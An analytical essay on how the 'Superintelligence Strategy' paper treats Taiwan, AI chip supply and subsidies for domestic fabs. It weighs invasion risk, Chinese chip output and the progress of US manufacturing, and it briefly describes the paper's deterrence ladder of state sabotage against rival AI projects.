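# Taiwan and AI chip supply in the "Superintelligence Strategy" paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

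## The paper's three pillars and what it says about Taiwan

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a policy paper on AI and national security that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. It discusses how states should act as AI developers approach superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Part of the paper concerns Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Factories there make most of the world's high-end AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the West could lose its lead in AI if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, and that governments should subsidize domestic chip factories.

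Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, and was an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The three published a standard version of about ten pages and an expert version roughly three times as long, which they revised on April 14, 2025. The section numbers below come from the expert version.

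Hendrycks explained the timing that March in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier for the podcast of the legal publication Lawfare. He said AI systems were improving quickly at software engineering and other work that takes a lot of reasoning, and the contest between the United States and China had become much closer. A year earlier, other strategists had proposed that the US race ahead in a new Manhattan Project and then dictate terms. Hendrycks thought that plan no longer looked robust, because neither country could count on a substantial lead.

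### The three pillars

Deterrence is the best-known part of the paper. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states have a motive to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because its success would threaten them whether or not the rival kept control of the system. If the rival kept control, it might be able to dominate them, perhaps by developing weapons that cancel out their nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, every state would be in danger. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and calls an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack."

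Such attacks sit on an escalation ladder. The lowest step is espionage, through which a state learns how far its rival has got. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model, its training data or the factories that make its chips, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, a state can turn to open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or a nearby power plant. Physical strikes on datacenters come next, followed by wider hostilities in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless," since disabling the power plant would be enough. Superintelligence Strategy therefore recommends building datacenters far from cities, where a power plant that serves only a datacenter can be disabled without cutting off hospitals and homes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want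 governments to tell each other in advance what the steps on the ladder are, so that no one escalates by accident. Critics dispute whether threats of this kind would work at all.

The nonproliferation pillar targets terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats of sabotage are unlikely to deter. It has three parts: governments track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling; developers protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft; and developers build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the chips to enriched uranium. Both are physical goods that are very hard to make and that a dangerous project needs in quantity, so a government that knows where they are has some control over who can build what. Hendrycks and Schmidt presented the idea to a wider public in a TIME op-ed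 on March 6, 2025, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, calling for tight records of chip movements, built-in limits on what the chips may do, and federal powers to shut down illicit trade routes.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate, Hendrycks wrote that the paper's measures are meant to keep large amounts of computing power from rogue states and non-state groups. Denying it to powerful states is "worth considering" but not the focus, though the uranium comparison can give the impression that the goal is to starve China of chips. He argued that great powers would want each other to keep good records, for the same reason that the US wants Russia to know where its own fissile material is.

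Competitiveness, the last pillar, is about national strength. The summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists four priorities:

- bringing AI into weapons, intelligence work and military command
- making AI chips at home
- legal rules that hold AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to the spirit of existing law
- political stability, chiefly by softening the disruption that automation causes

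The Taiwan argument belongs to the second of these. Hendrycks mentioned another role for chips in the strategy to Frazier, almost in passing. States that give up racing for superintelligence will still compete, and he would rather they compete in robotics, drones or "making AI chips," where winning does not frighten a rival into sabotage.

### How an AI chip is made

Dependence on Taiwan means something fairly specific, and it helps to follow a chip through production.

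American companies lead in chip design, the first step in making AI chips. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs processors with tens of billions of transistors, and AMD and Google design rival ones. None of the three owns a factory that could make them. China also has capable chip designers, above all Huawei.

A fab, or chip factory, then makes the chip from the design. Machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project part of the circuit onto it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and add new material, repeating the process layer by layer for several months. The most demanding layers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Japanese and American firms provide much of the other equipment. But Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns most of the fabs that make the leading AI chips,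 and most of its advanced fabs are in Taiwan.

An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) went too far in stating that only Taiwan and South Korea had foundries, meaning fabs that make chips for other firms, able to produce chips below 10 nanometers. (The figure is a label for a generation of technology, and smaller is newer.) By March 2025, TSMC had already begun volume production at its first advanced fab in Arizona, and the Chinese foundry SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips, although with older machines and at higher cost. The editorial was about right, though, on where most of the capacity was. It also cited a forecast from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, that in 2032 the United States would have almost 30 percent of world capacity for these chips, Europe and Japan about 12 percent, and China 2 percent. The forecast rested on investment plans, which can change.

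An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips wired together vertically. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The third supplier, Micron, is American, though it has large memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan. When Huawei announced an ambitious line of AI chips in 2025, the newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* that China could not produce this memory at scale and was asking Washington to relax export controls on it.

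Advanced packaging mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that data can move between them quickly. Ordinary chip packaging is cheap and widespread, but advanced packaging is expensive and concentrated, and TSMC does most of it, also mainly in Taiwan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a government-run effort to build superintelligence would have to guard against, treats fabrication and packaging as a single vulnerability because both are "largely done in Taiwan" and moving them would take years.

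The chain runs through the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, nearly all of them American allies or partners. The research firm Rhodium Group still saw it that way in August 2026. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, rates the "G7+", broadly the rich democracies, as dominant in semiconductors, and China as dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy. Much of the West's strength in chips is also a source of exposure, because two of the four steps take place in Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

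### Why chips matter so much to the authors

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses an argument about labor to justify treating AI chips differently from the many other goods that come from risky places. The argument is in section 3.1.1, well before the passage on Taiwan.

"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that a nation's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. Economic power has long depended on a country's wealth and the size of its workforce. If AI agents become able to do the work of skilled employees, chips would in effect add to that workforce. Agents are software and easy to copy, but each running copy needs computing hardware, so the number a country could use would depend on its chip supply. The value of their work would depend on how capable the AI is. With equally good AI, a country with twice as many chips would have roughly twice the artificial workforce.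 A country could also expand this workforce by buying more chips, without waiting twenty years for new workers to grow up.

Hendrycks told Frazier that he guessed OpenAI had about 200 researchers. If an AI could do research as well as they do, he said, a company could run 100,000 copies of it, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. He used these illustrative figures to explain how superintelligence might arrive suddenly, but the economic claim relies on the same reasoning, since hardware limits the number of copies.

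Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also argues that computing power will be central to US-China rivalry and the global balance of power, according to the newsletter Faster, Please! in its *Week in Review 46*. The economist Samuel Hammond is less sure that the gains will go to whoever has the best AI. He noted that the US had spent forty years moving into services, entertainment, law and finance, all of which he expects AI to make cheap, Defense One (2025) reported. He could imagine a world in which Americans build human-level AI "but China is the one that puts it in factories" and gets the growth.

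This is a problem for section 3.1.1. A chip running an agent that drafts contracts adds little to national power if contracts become nearly free, while the same chip may add a lot by running a factory, if the country has a factory for it to run. On Hammond's account, the number of chips would still matter, but not by itself. In the same remarks, he still called for a second round of American subsidies for chipmaking.

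The labor argument concerns the chips a country can use, and a country can import those, as the US has done for years. Where the chips are made matters only if the imports might stop. If section 3.1.1 is right, a war in Taiwan would cut off the supply of new AI workers along with the supply of chips.

### Where Taiwan appears

"Superintelligence Strategy" devotes little text to Taiwan, given how much weight the point carries. The abstract mentions neither Taiwan nor chip making, and describes competitiveness as states "bolstering their economies and militaries through AI." The executive summary has one sentence on the subject, which says that domestic capacity for high-end chips would secure supply and "sidestep geopolitical risks in Taiwan." The introduction also mentions Taiwan briefly. The main argument is in section 6.2.1, which covers the West's dependence, the danger of an invasion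 or blockade, how either would affect the lead in AI, and the proposal for subsidies. Taiwan comes up once more in section 6.4.1, as the subject of a sample question for AI forecasting tools.

"Superintelligence Strategy" ends its competitiveness chapter by ranking dependence on Taiwan above the chapter's other points, introducing it with the words "Most importantly." A figure in the same chapter links this dependence to the labor argument by listing domestic chip manufacturing as the response to the "shifting basis of power." The appendix suggests measuring progress by the percentage of high-end AI chips that a country makes at home.

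Given that ranking, the subject gets surprisingly little space, about a page in Section 6.2.1. Hendrycks and colleagues also tell readers at the end of the deterrence chapter that they may skip the next two chapters, and readers who do so will miss the Taiwan argument entirely.

The authors later stressed different points to different audiences. In the LessWrong post, Hendrycks highlighted four arguments: security against terrorists rather than superpowers, chip tracking, superweapons, and the case against an AI Manhattan Project. Taiwan was not among them, though he was choosing for readers who care mostly about losing control of AI. The TIME op-ed, written for the general public, calls reliance on Taiwan "a glaring vulnerability." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, summarized the paper for policymakers in *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* and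 reduced the competitiveness pillar to domestic chip manufacturing and legal frameworks for AI agents.

Section 6.2.1 is probably short because the worry about Taiwan was already familiar in Washington. In so little space, "Superintelligence Strategy" mostly asserts its premises about a war and its effects, and the evidence for or against them has to come largely from other people's work.

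## Would a war over Taiwan reverse the West's lead in AI chips?

Hendrycks and colleagues grant in section 6.2.1 that the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips today. They argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could reverse it, on four premises:

1. Taiwan is the only source of high-end AI chips.
2. Many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance that China will invade within a decade.
3. Every year China puts as much into its own chip manufacturing as the entire US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American fabs, so it could ride out the shock.
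4. An invasion would therefore damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's.

### Taiwan's share of production

Taiwan is close to being the "sole source" of the AI chips that American companies buy. Lawfare reports that virtually all leading AI chips come from Taiwan. Chmura, an American economic data firm, found that as of January 2026, Taiwan supplied 94 percent of US imports of graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip. But a wafer made in Arizona and sent to Taiwan for packaging can count as a Taiwanese import when it returns, so Taiwan's share of wafers alone is probably lower. In 2022, before TSMC's Arizona fab opened, the think tank Defense Priorities repeated an older estimate that TSMC made over 92 percent of the world's advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

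The dependence also goes well beyond TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan. AMD's rival system needs Taiwanese firms for packaging and server assembly, and OpenAI went to TSMC for its first in-house chip. A new fab elsewhere would replace only part of this supply chain.

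The premise fails for China. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on the mainland, and China is the rival that the whole argument is about.

### How likely an invasion is

The paper cites no source for its "many analysts." Their estimate of a 10 percent chance over ten years is modest, at about 1 percent a year.

The latest US assessments are less alarming than those of a few years ago, at least about the near future. Reuters (2026) reported that in late 2025 the Pentagon still described China as preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their view that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as "extremely challenging," with a high risk of failure.

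By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. An anti-corruption purge has delayed military preparations and reduced a military commission from seven active members to two, including Xi Jinping. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official said that if the ruling party wins again, "2028 becomes pretty sporty." Michael DeSombre, a senior US diplomat, said in Taipei Times' *Strait war risk exaggerated* (2026) that investors were overestimating the chance of a conflict by 2027, though his job gives him a reason to sound reassuring.

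None of these officials gave odds for a whole decade. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on threats over the next year, and the October reporting delays the danger but doesn't remove it. Even if the risk before 2028 were zero, a risk of about 1.5 percent a year from 2028 to early 2035 would be enough to reach the paper's 10 percent. The premise is plausible, given that China's government has told its military to be ready, but "Superintelligence Strategy" should have said whose estimate it was.

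### What China spends on its chip industry

The claim about Chinese spending is the weakest of the four as written. Its only citation is a Reuters report on the third phase of China's national chip investment fund, which started in 2024 with $47.5 billion. That is similar in total to the CHIPS Act, which provided $52.7 billion over five years. But China has launched these phases five years apart, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, rather than every year, and the new one has a fifteen-year term. If its managers invested everything in the first five years, they would spend $9.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of the CHIPS Act's total.

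Provincial governments, state banks and tax breaks also support Chinese chipmakers. Total support could be several times larger than the fund and might reach the level that Hendrycks and colleagues give, but their citation doesn't show that it does.

Spending is a poor guide to AI chip output. China's 2015 industrial plan called for Chinese firms to make 40 percent of the chips used in China by 2020, but Defense Priorities notes that they made 5.9 percent. A Wuhan company whose founder had no expertise in semiconductors reportedly took in $1.9 billion of state investment, loans and deposits before it failed. Much of the later money has gone into older kinds of chip. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that China's "breakneck expansion" in those chips could drive competitors out of business, which is a real problem but separate from the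 supply of AI chips.

### What each side would lose

China's AI chip industry has grown quickly and is still small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million or so. Huawei's best chip of the year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two, Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. (The unit for such comparisons is the "H100-equivalent," the power of one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022. It counts peak operations per second, and as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions, it leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.)

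Huawei has two bottlenecks, chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. *Geopolitics of AI*, a report from Epoch AI, where Somala works, projects that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. That projection depends on Nvidia continuing to grow, and a war over Taiwan would end that growth.

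China would also lose chips in an invasion, because it still uses many made in Taiwan. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that domestic suppliers had passed half of the Chinese market. But Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips into China in the first half of the year, 34 percent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor note citing the market researcher IDC. Some Chinese designers may depend on TSMC too. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that regulators in Beijing are considering a rule to stop firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, and interprets this as a sign that China already expects to do without Taiwan.

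Smuggling adds to China's exposure to a war over Taiwan, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan whether or not they reach China legally. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China had. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, count more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China.

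In an invasion, the West would lose nearly all of its new AI chips and China would lose at least a third of its own, going by IDC's count. The West would lose the larger share, as "Superintelligence Strategy" says. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But that study traced chips of all kinds through the whole economy, including in a scenario for a shock in Taiwan, while "Superintelligence Strategy" makes its claim only about AI. China could suffer the worse recession even if the United States suffered the worse shortage of AI chips.

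### Installed chips and new chips

The West's lead in AI chips consists mostly of chips that companies have installed, and a war over Taiwan would leave those in American datacenters where they are. In a figure caption, "Superintelligence Strategy" says an invasion would remove the West's access to "new AI chips," a phrase that excludes those already installed.

The West's lead is very large. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including what China makes itself. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner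 Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one.

But new chips arrive so fast that losing the supply would hurt Western companies almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If Western supply had been cut off for all of 2025, Western companies would have ended the year with roughly a third of the computing power they actually had.

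A hypothetical example shows how long a lead in installed chips might last. Suppose the West has 100 units of computing power and China has 15. China makes 10 units in the first year of the war, and its output grows by 50 percent a year. The example assumes that no chips wear out and that each year's chips arrive at a steady rate.

| Years after the war begins | West, no new chips | West, 12 units a year made at home | China, normal output | China, output halved |
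|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 112 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 124 | 40 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 136 | 62.5 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 148 | 96.3 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 160 | 146.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 172 | 222.8 | 118.9 |

If the West gets no new chips, China catches up after about 4.1 years. If fabs in the West make 12 units a year, it takes about 5.2 years. If the war halves China's output and the West makes nothing, it takes about 5.5 years. If the West makes 12 units a year and the war halves China's output, it takes about 7.1 years.

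The starting stock of 15 is close to the real ratio, but 10 units of new output is a high estimate for China. If two-thirds of the Western stock is again less than a year old, Huawei's 4 percent of Nvidia's output is at most about 3 units. Other Chinese designers would add to that, though not all of them could keep producing without Taiwan. Starting from 3 units a year, China would need about 6.7 years to catch up. The growth rate matters as much as the starting output. With 10 units a year and no growth, China would need 8.5 years.

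On these numbers, an invasion would stop the West's lead from growing, and China would then gradually reduce it over several years, long enough for the West to build some fabs elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that several years is a long time in AI, and that old chips fail or become too expensive to run, which would shorten every figure in the example. They could also point out that their claim is about AI capabilities, which depend on more than chips. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the US lead in models as months, despite a lead in chips many times larger. China might therefore pull ahead in AI well before it had as many chips as the West, especially if the West had to ration its own.

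### Whether China could use captured fabs

Many earlier warnings about Taiwan were about China taking over the island's fabs. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the US could go from two generations ahead to "maybe two generations behind." In 2022, Schmidt and Graham Allison wrote of the need to deter Beijing from "seizing the chips that power American electronics."

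Defense Priorities, which collected both remarks, thinks this fear is overblown. Fighting could easily damage the fabs, and the occupiers would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. Even an undamaged, fully staffed fab would need supplies that the US and its allies control. ASML, for instance, has its own network of specialized suppliers and already obeys Western export restrictions. Taiwan's fabs would be "a hollow prize" if those countries cut China off.

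This is a good reply to Work and to Schmidt in 2022. It is a much weaker objection to the 2025 paper, which never says that China would run the captured fabs. If TSMC's fabs stop, the West loses its new chips, whoever controls the fabs.

The need for foreign supplies does weaken the final step of the argument, from a Western loss to a Chinese "decisive advantage." After an invasion, China would have to overtake the West with fabs on the mainland, which also need foreign supplies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, already blames controls on chipmaking equipment for Chinese firms' failure to make AI chips at scale. Allied governments would presumably tighten those controls in a war, and South Korean memory would become even harder to get. China might make less progress than it would have in peacetime.

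The contest would then be between SMIC and whatever the West could make outside Taiwan. To match Huawei's 2026 output, fabs in the United States, South Korea and Japan would need to supply only about 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia now sells, although they would also need packaging plants outside Taiwan to finish the chips. China could make that harder. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reported that more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originates in China, which also has some 90 percent of the rare earths they need. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes American self-sufficiency in chips as unrealistic, but argues that second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage.

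### If China blockaded Taiwan instead

The paper's 10 percent figure covers an invasion only. A blockade would affect chips differently, mainly because it could leave the fabs intact.

AI chips are small and valuable enough to export by air, so a purely naval blockade might stop Taiwan's imports before its chip exports. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and fabs need constant power as well as gases and chemicals from abroad. Chmura was already warning of energy and helium shortages in Taiwan in 2026, without a blockade. Production would stop once supplies ran low, but it could restart after the blockade ended. After an invasion, rebuilding wrecked fabs and replacing their engineers could take many years.

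A short blockade would therefore probably not reverse the lead. In the invented example, China has only 25 units to the West's 100 after the West has gone a year without new chips, and the West could then start buying again. Losing a year of supply would still be a significant setback, given how fast the stock now grows. A blockade lasting several years would have effects much closer to those of an invasion.

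China could also let some shipments through and block others. That would give it bargaining power over every company and government waiting for chips, even if the West's lead in computing power barely changed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention bargaining power only briefly, as one benefit of making chips at home, but in a blockade it could matter more than the lead.

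## Making AI chips at home: the proposal, its reception and its progress

Hendrycks and colleagues want nations to build advanced AI chip fabs "within their own territories." They accept that this costs more than buying from Taiwan, and propose that governments cover the difference with subsidies. They add that domestic fabs could increase the supply of chips.

"Superintelligence Strategy" compares the plan to the Manhattan Project, which paid for uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as well as weapons design at Los Alamos. The comparison works for cost, since Oak Ridge took more than half of the project's budget and fabs are likewise the expensive part of the chip industry. It works less well once the plant is open. The US government owned Oak Ridge, used everything it made and had no cheaper supplier. A US fab has to compete with fabs in Taiwan for orders and needs new machines every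 few years to keep winning them, so a subsidy that helps build it may not be enough.

Section 6.2.1 gives no budget, timetable or target share, and it does not cover advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory. A country could follow its advice and still send every wafer to Taiwan for packaging, which is roughly what the United States has done so far.

Schmidt had already argued for American fabs as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission's *Final Report* (March 2021) warned that most cutting-edge chips came from a single plant, 110 miles across the water from America's main rival. Its recommendations were more specific than those in the 2025 paper. The commission wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to have several sources of cutting-edge chips on its own soil, and it backed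 a 40 percent tax credit for new fabs. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided a 25 percent credit and $39 billion for factories. Subsidies for fabs were therefore already American law when "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared in March 2025. The paper mainly added a new reason for them, the prospect of chips doing the work of employees.

### Chips from home or from allies

At the end of the competitiveness chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues word the remedy differently, writing that Western countries should develop "guaranteed supply chains" for AI chips. Supply chains can cross borders, so a fab in Japan or South Korea might meet this goal, whereas in section 6.2.1 they call for each nation to have its own fabs.

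A fab at home keeps supplying chips if an ally withholds its own or a war closes the Pacific to shipping. But a leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and few countries buy enough advanced chips to keep one running at full capacity. If every Western country built its own, most would pay a lot for small, inefficient plants. Allies that work together can share the cost and use existing plants, such as Samsung's advanced fabs in South Korea. But South Korea and Japan are also close to China, and a war over Taiwan could easily spread to them.

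The Taipei Times editorial, by Edoardo Campanella and John Haigh of the Harvard Kennedy School, favored working with allies. They argued that reshoring alone could not work because the supply chain is spread so widely and no one could quickly recreate a company like ASML. This is a good argument against complete self-sufficiency but a weaker one against section 6.2.1, since an American fab can run on Dutch machines, and those already installed would keep running for a while if deliveries stopped.

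Washington has since pursued both policies, and they sometimes conflict. It leads Pax Silica, an agreement among the US and partner countries to secure the supply chain for AI. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among its 14 signatories as of April 2026. Taiwan has endorsed it without joining. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the agreement as a way to build a long-term allied supply of AI chips. Yet the Trump administration is also threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they make more chips in America, according to Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026). The threat puts domestic production ahead of allied production, since both companies already make chips in South Korea.

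### How the proposal was received

The paper's proposal to make more chips in the United States drew little argument, because nearly everyone in Washington can support the idea in principle. Reviewers also had less reason to examine the competitiveness chapter, which can seem like an afterthought in a paper about deterrence.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are typical. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable, such as clear red lines and certainty about who attacked, and find each missing or doubtful in MAIM. They still consider many of the actions in "Superintelligence Strategy" worth taking, "especially with regard to ensuring non-proliferation and competitiveness," and note that their own institute recommends both. Their subject is MAIM, so they don't discuss fabs or Taiwan. Their endorsement shows that someone can reject the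 deterrence pillar and keep the competitiveness one, but it is little evidence about whether subsidized fabs are a good use of money.

The dispute in March 2025 was over how to get chip fabs built in the United States. The Taipei Times editorial noted that President Trump was calling the CHIPS Act a waste of money and trying to roll it back. He wanted American fabs too, but thought tariffs would bring them without grants.

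### How many AI chips the United States makes

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the percentage of high-end AI chips a country makes domestically as a measure. In March 2025, the US figure was close to zero. The figure for late 2026 depends on what counts as manufacturing.

The US now makes some AI chip wafers. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the fab had made some of Nvidia's GB300 processors by July 2026.

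TSMC doesn't publish how many AI chips come from Arizona, but a reasonable guess is that the US makes less than 10 percent of them. The Stimson Center puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for the US, South Korea and everyone else. AI chips may not follow that average, but they share the Arizona fab with chips for phones and watches. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026.

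The guess also depends on whether the percentage is a share of world production or of American demand. The United States gets some 72 percent of the world's AI chip wafers, so if Arizona made 5 percent of the world's total, that would be about 7 percent of what the country uses. The Trump administration measures against American demand, and aims to meet 40 percent of it with advanced chips made in the United States by the end of Trump's term.

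The figure falls to roughly zero if it includes only chips that are also packaged in the US. Saleem found that GB300 processors made in Arizona are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. The wafer figure therefore overstates how many chips Americans would have if Taiwan were cut off.

SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, and Lee reports that mass production should start in the second half of 2029. The memory chips packaged there could still come from South Korea. An AI processor with its wafer, packaging and memory all made in America is unlikely before the end of the decade.

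Most of the dates for TSMC's plants in Phoenix come from *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). The equipment dates come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the packaging date comes from *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (Electronics360, 2026).

| Plant | Stage in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | Operating, and profitable | Since late 2024 |
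| Second fab (3 nm) | Building finished in 2025, equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab (2 nm and below) | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation under way by July | Reportedly by 2030 |
| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

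TSMC brought the second fab forward from 2028 because its American customers pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The share of the newest AI chips made in the United States could still fall before it rises. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest processor need TSMC's 3-nanometer process, CNAS reports, and Arizona can't offer that until the second half of 2027. TSMC started making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind. A count of all AI chips would not show this lag, and the paper doesn't define "high-end" in its metric.

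Intel could raise the American share without TSMC. It makes advanced chips in Arizona and has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico. In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for about $8.9 billion, most of it from CHIPS Act grants already promised to the company. The Taipei Times reported in 2026 that the stake had gained $43 billion, helped by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had pressed large customers, including Nvidia, to make deals with Intel. The gain is good for taxpayers, but it comes from Intel's share price and doesn't show that Intel is making more AI chips. TSMC still makes Nvidia's and Google's leading processors.

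### Who is paying

TSMC's plan for Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The company added $100 billion in March 2025, the month the paper came out, and another $100 billion in July 2026. The full plan is for 10 fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Trump gave the total as $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reported.

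Grants cover little of this. TSMC's CHIPS Act award was $6.6 billion, about 2.5 percent of the current plan, though the plan was much smaller when the government made the award. The tax credit is worth more. In July 2025, Congress raised it from 25 to 35 percent for fabs on which construction starts by the end of 2026. On a single $20 billion fab, it comes to $7 billion. The US is therefore subsidizing fabs much as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, although the president had called the CHIPS Act a waste.

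Chipmakers build too little partly because of cost, but also because they fear that demand won't last. CNAS describes how they overbuilt after the pandemic, lost money, and then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI took off. TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand would last. A construction subsidy lowers the cost of a fab but doesn't make its chips more likely to sell. If this caution is the main obstacle, a promise to buy chips from American fabs might do more than a larger grant, though TSMC may not need such a promise now, while AI companies are buying every chip they can get.

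Tariffs have had less effect than the attention to them suggests. In January 2026 the US put a 25 percent duty on some advanced chips but exempted those for American datacenters. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of the year as a result. Companies equipping American datacenters therefore had almost no tax reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. The administration was due to review the exemption by July 1 but had published nothing by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that Lutnick has since said a broad chip tariff is coming and that companies committed to manufacturing in the US would be exempt.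 The threat of that tariff may matter more than the current duty, because chipmakers can avoid the new tariff by investing in US manufacturing.

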